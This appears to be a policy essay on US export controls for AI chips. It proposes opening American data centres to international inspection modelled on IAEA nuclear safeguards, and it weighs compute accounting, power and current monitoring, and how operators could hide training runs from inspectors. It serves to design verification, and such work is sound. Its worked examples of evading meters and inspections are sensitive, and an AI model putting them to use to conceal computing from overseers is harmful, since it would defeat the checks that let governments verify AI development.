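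The November rule dropped the tiers, which removed the European grievance and moved the burden to fewer countries. Critics in those countries could still object that the rule ranks them by status, because BIS names five countries as unusually risky and lets the Secretary of Commerce add more. Singapore or Brazil can point out that it is under no arms embargo and has made no promise that it might be breaking. Washington answers that it judges the risk of diversion, not the country's rank. Import figures give this some support, since chips went to South-East Asia in quantities that local demand did not obviously explain. The case of the Emirates, whose export controls BIS praised, also suggests that a country can improve its position. But Emirati companies improved theirs mainly by being on a list, and the easiest way for the two listed there to stay on it is to become American.

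The commercial complaint is stronger. The exemption in the five countries depends on where a company has its headquarters, so it gives Amazon or Microsoft an advantage in Malaysia over a Malaysian competitor. In 1967 the Germans only feared that inspection would cost them orders, whereas here the government demanding the checks has written its own companies' advantage into the rule. BIS could reply that American companies are within reach of American courts, so the threat of a fine or prosecution deters them more than it would a firm in Johor. That is a reasonable ground for treating them differently, but the Malaysian firm still has to wait for a licence. Israeli chip designers have a related grievance, since Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those that BIS has not already approved.

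The commercial burden includes delay and the disclosure of secrets. A data centre has to tell its supplier about its customers, and the supplier may also sell to the data centre's competitors or, like some chip companies, have business interests in the same market. IAEA inspectors at least had a duty not to disclose what they learned.

The security objection divides countries differently than it did in the 1960s. Malaysia does not give up a weapon by disclosing that a Chinese company rents its chips, so most host countries stand to lose money. For China, the objection is close to the old one. BIS justifies the rule by saying that advanced models could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Models in American hands could help with the same things, and no foreigner checks whether they do.

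Washington does not really dispute this inequality. In announcing the rule, BIS (2026) called the United States the global leader in the technology and committed to spreading it for "legitimate commercial purposes". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said more bluntly in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the best American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". In the 1960s American officials told critics that they were asking for nothing they would not accept themselves. Moolenaar made no such claim, and because the rule is meant to preserve an American lead, an offer of equal treatment would be no answer to China.

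## What an offer to open American AI data centres would have to contain

In the 1960s American officials could fairly say that IAEA inspectors did much the same work at Yankee as at a Japanese reactor. An equivalent offer on AI would send the same inspectors into data centres in Virginia and Malaysia, to follow the same procedures and put the same burden on owners.

To make such an offer, Washington would have to hand some of the checks it carries out abroad to an international body, as it handed its inspections in Japan to the IAEA in 1963, and then let that body into American sites. Extending BIS's own rules to data centres in Virginia would not be enough. American companies would then have the same paperwork as Malaysian ones, but only the Malaysian companies would be answering to a foreign government.

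Most proposals for international agreements on AI go further than BIS's rules and cover the amount of computing used to train a model. A training run consists of an enormous number of additions and multiplications, and models trained with more of them tend to be more capable. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ as a warning level. An offer that covered only locations and customers would match what Washington asks now. If it also covered training runs, the United States would be making a promise that somebody might want to break, and inspectors could check for violations.

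### How inspectors could account for computing

Nuclear fuel is easier to check than computing. An inspector who came to Yankee after three months could still find every fuel element in the core or the pool. A chip looks the same after three months on a secret training run as after three months idle, so inspectors need a record made while the chips are running.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that the chips keep this record themselves. Their built-in software would occasionally save a copy of the model's weights, and developers would keep enough information to prove which training run it came from. Governments would monitor chip sales so that nobody could collect a large untracked stock. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, doubt that today's chips are secure enough for such methods, since individual researchers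 with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' hardware. One alternative they describe is compute accounting, in which inspectors use measurements taken outside the chips to estimate how much computing a site has done, then compare that with the work the operator declares.

The principle is the same as for plutonium at West Valley:

unexplained computing = computing the site did − computing the declared work needed

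The steps would be:

1. The operator lists its chips by serial number, and inspectors examine a random sample.
2. Electricity meters on the servers record when the chips are active. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has interfered with the meters.
3. The operator declares what the chips did, such as training a model or answering customers' questions, and keeps the code, data and results.
4. Inspectors rerun random pieces of the declared work on computers that both sides have secured, to see whether they get the same results.
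5. Inspectors calculate how many hours of chip time the declared work needed, and subtract this from the hours the meters recorded.

Counting chips is the most familiar step, and people may already have deceived inspectors doing it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. Inspectors would therefore have to test the machines as well as check their labels.

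The sample can be fairly small. Suppose that 750 chips have left a site of 100,000, which is about the number that one Chinese customer can rent abroad before BIS requires a licence. Each random check has a 0.75 per cent chance of hitting a missing chip, so the chance that n checks all miss is

(1 − 0.0075)ⁿ

With 400 checks this is about 5 per cent.

The last step is the hardest, because a chip rarely works at its top speed. It waits for data from memory or from other chips, and the share of its peak rate that it achieves is called utilisation. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation can be anything from below 1 per cent to about 90. The chip-hours that the declared work explains are

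declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

An operator with something to hide would want inspectors to believe its utilisation was low, because the declared work would then seem to need more chip time than it did.

### A site with 100,000 chips

Take an imaginary site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about the speed of an H100. At 30 per cent utilisation the site does

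100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations a day

If inspectors cannot explain 5 per cent of this, the operator could be hiding 1.3 × 10²³ operations a day. At that rate, a secret run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 77 days. A run of 10²⁶ would take about 770 days, by which time the model would probably be out of date. At a site with 500,000 chips and the same 5 per cent gap, a run of 10²⁶ would take only about five months. Inspectors would therefore need a smaller percentage error at larger sites, as they did with plutonium at reprocessing plants.

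A wrong figure for utilisation can open a much bigger gap. In 30 days the 100,000 chips run for 72 million chip-hours, and at 30 per cent utilisation they do 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If the operator's engineers secretly reached 40 per cent, they could do the declared work in 54 million chip-hours and use the remaining 18 million for 2.6 × 10²⁵ hidden operations. Inspectors could prevent this by assuming 40 per cent, but then an honest operator that only managed 30 could not explain a quarter of its chip time. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help such operators become more efficient, which would also save them money. They acknowledge that this would transfer technology, which governments may not like.

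Inspectors may not be able to avoid the problem by calculating the number of operations from the electricity the chips use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured Nvidia's A100 chips and found that the energy an operation uses varies widely with the kind of arithmetic. They calculated that, in the worst case, even a perfect power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of a chip's full capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because capacity is defined for the declared kind of arithmetic, and some simpler kinds run faster. In a trial, the researchers hid work equal to 41 per cent of capacity.

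The limit fell to 5.9 per cent under the assumptions that inspectors could rerun the declared work and observe the chip's clock speed, that the chip was never cold, and that the hidden work resembled one of two measured AI workloads. Nobody yet has a usable way for outsiders to observe the clock speed.

The imaginary site could do 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations a day at full capacity, so these shares translate into days as follows.

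| Share of full capacity that could stay hidden | Days to reach 10²⁵ | Days to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 per cent (the 5 per cent gap at 30 per cent utilisation) | 77 | 770 |
| 5.9 per cent (power meter, every assumption granted) | 20 | 196 |
| 41 per cent (hidden in the trial) | 3 | 28 |
| 116 per cent (power meter, worst case) | 1 | 10 |

The conversion is rough, because Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips and give no figure for a whole site. But it suggests that a 5 per cent gap is optimistic, since that is about a quarter of what a power meter could guarantee under ideal conditions.

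Electrical measurements seem better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current one H200 chip drew while idle or doing permitted work, and fitted a program to flag anything that looked different. The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second recordings that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 hidden episodes in the test, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

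One false alarm every 8.8 hours is very good for a single chip, but at the same rate, monitors on 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. The method also requires the operator to be honest while inspectors record the permitted work, because an operator who trains a model during that period can teach the program to accept training. Kimpson used a small model and did not test the method against an operator who adapts to the detector.

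### What inspectors could use now

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Wasil and colleagues, divides the methods into those that need little or no access, those that need the inspected country's consent, and those that need rules about the chips themselves. A voluntary offer provides the consent, so it could make the most difference to methods that depend on access. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a register of where chips are, but only three include rerunning declared work.

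The methods are at very different stages.

| Method | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Visiting a site and checking serial numbers | In use for export checks, but slow and open to fakes |
| Estimating a chip's location from signal delays | Prototype on H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing a version |
| Metering a site's electricity | Ordinary equipment, but weak evidence of how much computing took place |
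| Recognising declared work from a chip's current | Laboratory test on one chip |
| Rerunning pieces of declared work | Proposal, with no complete defence against faked results |
| Chips that sign records of their own work | Early versions exist, with doubtful security |
| Reading the traffic between chips | Proposal |
| Confidential reports from employees | In use in other industries |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, though it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. The United States could therefore offer now to let inspectors count chips, read meters, compare customer records and interview staff. It could not honestly promise full compute accounting, which the first inspected sites would have to help develop.

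### From one site to a national list

The United States widened its nuclear offer in three stages, and an AI offer could follow them.

| | Trial site (1962) | Largest commercial site (1964) | National list (1967) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | One government research computer | One private site | All large sites without direct national security significance |
| Promise | The chips stay put and the log of their use is complete | Also, no undeclared training run above 10²⁶ operations | The same, at every listed site |
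| What the United States declares | Chips and hours of use | Chips, large customers and training runs | Sites and chips, with customers and runs at selected sites |
| Inspectors | A team from several governments' AI institutes | The same team, with some permanent staff | An international agency |
| Access | Any time, in marked rooms | Any time to meters and chips, with an escort | Full at selected sites, records only at the rest |
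| Confidentiality | Raw data stay on site, summaries are public | Raw data stay on site, results are pass or fail | The same as at the commercial site |
| Withdrawal | None for two years | Government only, on six months' notice | Government may remove a site after telling the agency |
| Who pays | The United States | The agency, with compensation for the owner | The agency's members |
| Legal basis | Contract with the laboratory | Contract or statute | Statute |

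For the trial, a computer at a national laboratory would fill the role of the Brookhaven reactors. The government owns such machines, so it could open one without a new law. Much of the work on them ends in published papers, so inspectors could rerun it without seeing a company's secrets. They would mainly test which inspection methods work on thousands of chips.

The laboratory should also try to cheat, perhaps by having its engineers hide training runs to see whether the inspectors find them. The United States apparently never ran such a test at its reactors. Baker and colleagues count pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to break the system among the field's most important needs. But a Malaysian company would learn little about the commercial burden of inspection from a trial on a public research machine, just as German manufacturers learned little from the Brookhaven reactors.

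The largest commercial site would be a better test, because its owner has secrets to protect from competitors. The promise about training runs would make a false declaration a breach, without limiting what the owner could train. Until accounting improves, inspectors would rely partly on staff to reveal false declarations. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people, and Baker and colleagues suggest that a company regularly send relevant employees to the inspectors' office for private visits of equal length, so that managers could not tell who had reported something.

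The inspectors' equipment would be expensive by the standards of nuclear inspection but cheap compared with the site. To rerun 1 per cent of the declared work at the same speed, inspectors would need about 1,000 chips of the same kind as the site's 100,000. At $30,000 each, a price that Baker and colleagues use for the H100, these chips would cost $30 million, against $3 billion for all 100,000 at the site.

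A national list would need a minimum site size. If Washington wants records abroad on any Chinese customer renting more than about 750 H100s, listing only American sites with at least 10,000 chips would not be equal treatment. Either the American list has to start at the same size or the foreign threshold has to rise.

The list of data centres would look like the nuclear one. The NRC's *U.S. Facilities Eligible for IAEA Safeguards* (2016) is 49 pages long and gives each plant's name, owner, location, licence, type and capacity. A data centre's entry would need to list its power supply and chips. Companies may consider the number of chips secret, so the government could publish the power supply, which outsiders can often estimate anyway, and give the chip count only to the agency.

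The agency would then choose sites from the list, as the IAEA does. With a small staff, it would do best to apply Australia's criteria from the 1970s and choose the sites where secrets and competition matter most, which would mean those where leading developers train their models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, goes much further and proposes a treaty with continuous on-site verification of chip use at every declared cluster. An offer meant to share the burden of inspection could leave most sites unvisited because, unlike that treaty, it would not be meant to prevent dangerous training.

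Inspectors would need wider access than they had at Brookhaven, where they could not enter the building next to the reactor. A data centre could run a hidden cable into a neighbouring hall or power the hall with an unmetered generator. Under the additional protocol, the IAEA already gets short-notice access to all buildings on the sites it selects in the United States, according to the Federal Register (2008). Inspectors of data centres would need the same access.

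The right to remove a site should be drafted more carefully than it was in 1977. If the government takes a data centre off the list, a model half-trained there under inspection could finish its training unobserved. The agreement should therefore require the operator to declare, before the site leaves, which models it is training and how many operations each has used so far. Inspectors could then at least report that they were no longer able to monitor those models.

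### Binding private owners

The IAEA has no power over an American company, so its access depends on American law. The NRC issued the necessary regulation, 10 CFR Part 75, in July 1980. The eCFR's *Safeguards on Nuclear Material*, the online edition of the regulation, shows how it works:

1. The NRC tells the owner in writing that its plant is subject to IAEA safeguards.
2. The owner sends information about the design and regular accounts of its nuclear material.
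3. The United States and the Agency negotiate an attachment for the plant, which sets out the routine inspections.
4. The NRC confirms each inspector's credentials, and the owner may not admit anyone it has not confirmed. If an inspector arrives unannounced, the owner has to telephone the NRC promptly.
5. An NRC employee stays with the inspector throughout. The owner may send someone too, but should not delay the inspector.

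An owner can consult the NRC if a visit would unduly interfere with its work or if its key staff are away. The regulation has the same national security exclusion as the agreement.

The NRC can impose all this because companies need permission to build a reactor or hold its fuel, but they don't need a federal licence to run chips in a data centre. For a single site, a contract with a willing owner might be enough, though the owner could break it and pay damages.

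A national list would require Congress to pass a law. The law would have to set the number of chips at which a site is covered, name a federal office to take the NRC's role, require owners to keep records and admit confirmed inspectors, and set a penalty for refusing. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a business whose owner objects, though it has made exceptions for closely regulated industries. Data centres are not obviously such an industry, so the law should also give the federal office a quick way to obtain a warrant.

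### Three kinds of site

A site where one developer does all its own work is the easiest to inspect, because a single company holds the list of chips, the logs and the training records. Suppose that 60 per cent of its computing goes into one large training run, 30 per cent into answering users and 10 per cent into thousands of small experiments. Inspectors could rerun parts of the training run. They could check the answers to users in a similar way, but would need to protect users' privacy. The experiments would be the most obvious place to hide something. If inspectors had time to check only half of them, the unchecked half would account for the whole 5 per cent gap in the earlier example.

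The operator of a shared cloud site may not know what its many customers run, but it knows how much computing they use, since the industry bills by the chip-hour. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing the computing capacity that cloud providers supply to each customer, which they rate as moderately effective and fairly intrusive. Inspectors could use these records to find customers who rent more than a set threshold. Only those customers would have to declare their work, so smaller ones would keep their privacy.

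A customer could get round this by renting a little from each of several clouds. Under BIS's rule an operator has to add up the chips in its own pooled network, but it cannot see what the customer rents from a rival. An international agency with records from all the clouds could work out the customer's total, which no operator knows. Some customers use AI chips for other purposes, such as modelling the weather. Baker and colleagues suggest that these customers could move to other kinds of chip, let inspectors examine the code, or agree a separate test for that work.

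A site that takes defence work is the hardest case. Suppose the military uses a fifth of the imaginary site, in a hall that inspectors cannot enter. The 20,000 chips there could do 5.2 × 10²³ operations a day and reach 10²⁶ in about 193 days. The closed hall would conceal four times as much computing as the 5 per cent gap in the whole site's accounts, and compute accounting in the open halls could not make up for it.

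If a site on the list took on defence work, it would be better to close only the hall used for that work, give it a separate power supply and declare how many chips it holds. If the government took the whole site off the list, companies might accept a small defence contract to avoid inspectors. The government could also do as it did with plutonium. If it needed 5,000 more chips for defence work, it would put 5,000 uninspected chips elsewhere under inspection, so that the total outside inspection did not grow. The substitutes would have to be connected to one another, because 5,000 chips scattered over fifty buildings cannot train a large model nearly as well as 5,000 in one hall.

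This protects the chip count but not a promise of peaceful use. The Defense Department can start using a model the day after it is trained in an inspected hall, and inspectors could not follow it there. The United States should therefore promise that its declarations are true, without promising that its computing is peaceful. The 1977 agreement took the same approach.

### What owners and foreign governments would object to

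The owners would worry most about theft of a model's weights, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Inspectors can count chips and read meters without touching the computers that hold the weights. Rerunning a training run is riskier, because the company has to load its weights, code and data onto machines that the inspectors also control.

Baker and colleagues suggest putting these machines in an inner room that the inspectors secure, inside a building that the company guards. The company would control everything that left the building, and the results could be as short as a pass or a fail. A machine could still have hidden functions. The two sides can reduce this danger by examining each other's equipment, but they cannot rule it out. A company would be right to refuse until someone had tried the arrangement. This is another reason to begin with the government's trial site,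 where inspectors could practise on models whose weights are already public.

Companies also have trade secrets that a thief could learn without copying any files. Kimpson and colleagues point out that researchers have used physical signals, such as the magnetic field around a chip, to work out the design of the model running on it. The inspectors' meters could therefore reveal the secrets they were meant to protect. The answer is to keep the recordings on site, where inspectors would read them under supervision, as IAEA inspectors do with some of their instruments. Some measurements might also have to be coarser, which would make the accounting less precise.

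American companies might still say that the terms were too demanding. Their objections would help Washington judge whether it is asking too much of data centres abroad.

Defence officials would object more narrowly that an adversary could learn something even from the number of chips in a closed hall, since a sudden increase might suggest a new military project. The government could report the number to the nearest thousand, and only twice a year. This would allow some room for cheating, but much less than omitting the hall from the accounts would.

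A practical difficulty is that no agency exists to inspect AI data centres. When the United States made its nuclear offer in 1960, the IAEA was three years old and already had a Board, a Statute and draft rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that an international network of AI safety institutes oversee audits under a future treaty, and staff from several institutes could form the first inspection team. They know more about testing models than about inspecting buildings, so they would need people with experience of the IAEA or of chemical weapons inspections.

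Sharing the work might also suit BIS. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald do not expect this to close the gap between its resources and its task. An agency that inspected data centres in Malaysia and Virginia would take over some of that task, but BIS would have to trust foreign inspectors to notice when a data centre had a Chinese customer.

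The objection that inspectors would learn little is harder to answer. With no limit on American AI training, a clean report on a Virginia data centre would reveal as little about American AI as a clean report on the Yankee reactor revealed about American warheads. Foreign companies would still gain from sharing the burden of inspection with American ones, but foreign governments worried about what American developers are building would learn only whether the declarations were true.

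Inspectors would learn more if the United States had agreed to a limit, such as no training run above 10²⁶ operations without safety tests. An American developer would then have a reason to cheat, and accurate accounts would be evidence that it had not cheated at that site, though it might have done so elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten think that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which located only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it had looked only for large sites.

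A hidden site with 10,000 chips at 30 per cent utilisation could do 10²⁵ operations in about 39 days, half the time an operator would need if it hid 5 per cent of the work at the inspected site. Better meters in Virginia would not detect such a site. Governments would have to track chips from the factory, which is feasible because one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced ones. The United States could add its own chip purchases to the offer. Inspectors would then compare Nvidia's American sales with the chips at listed sites and in declared closed halls, and ask where the rest had gone.
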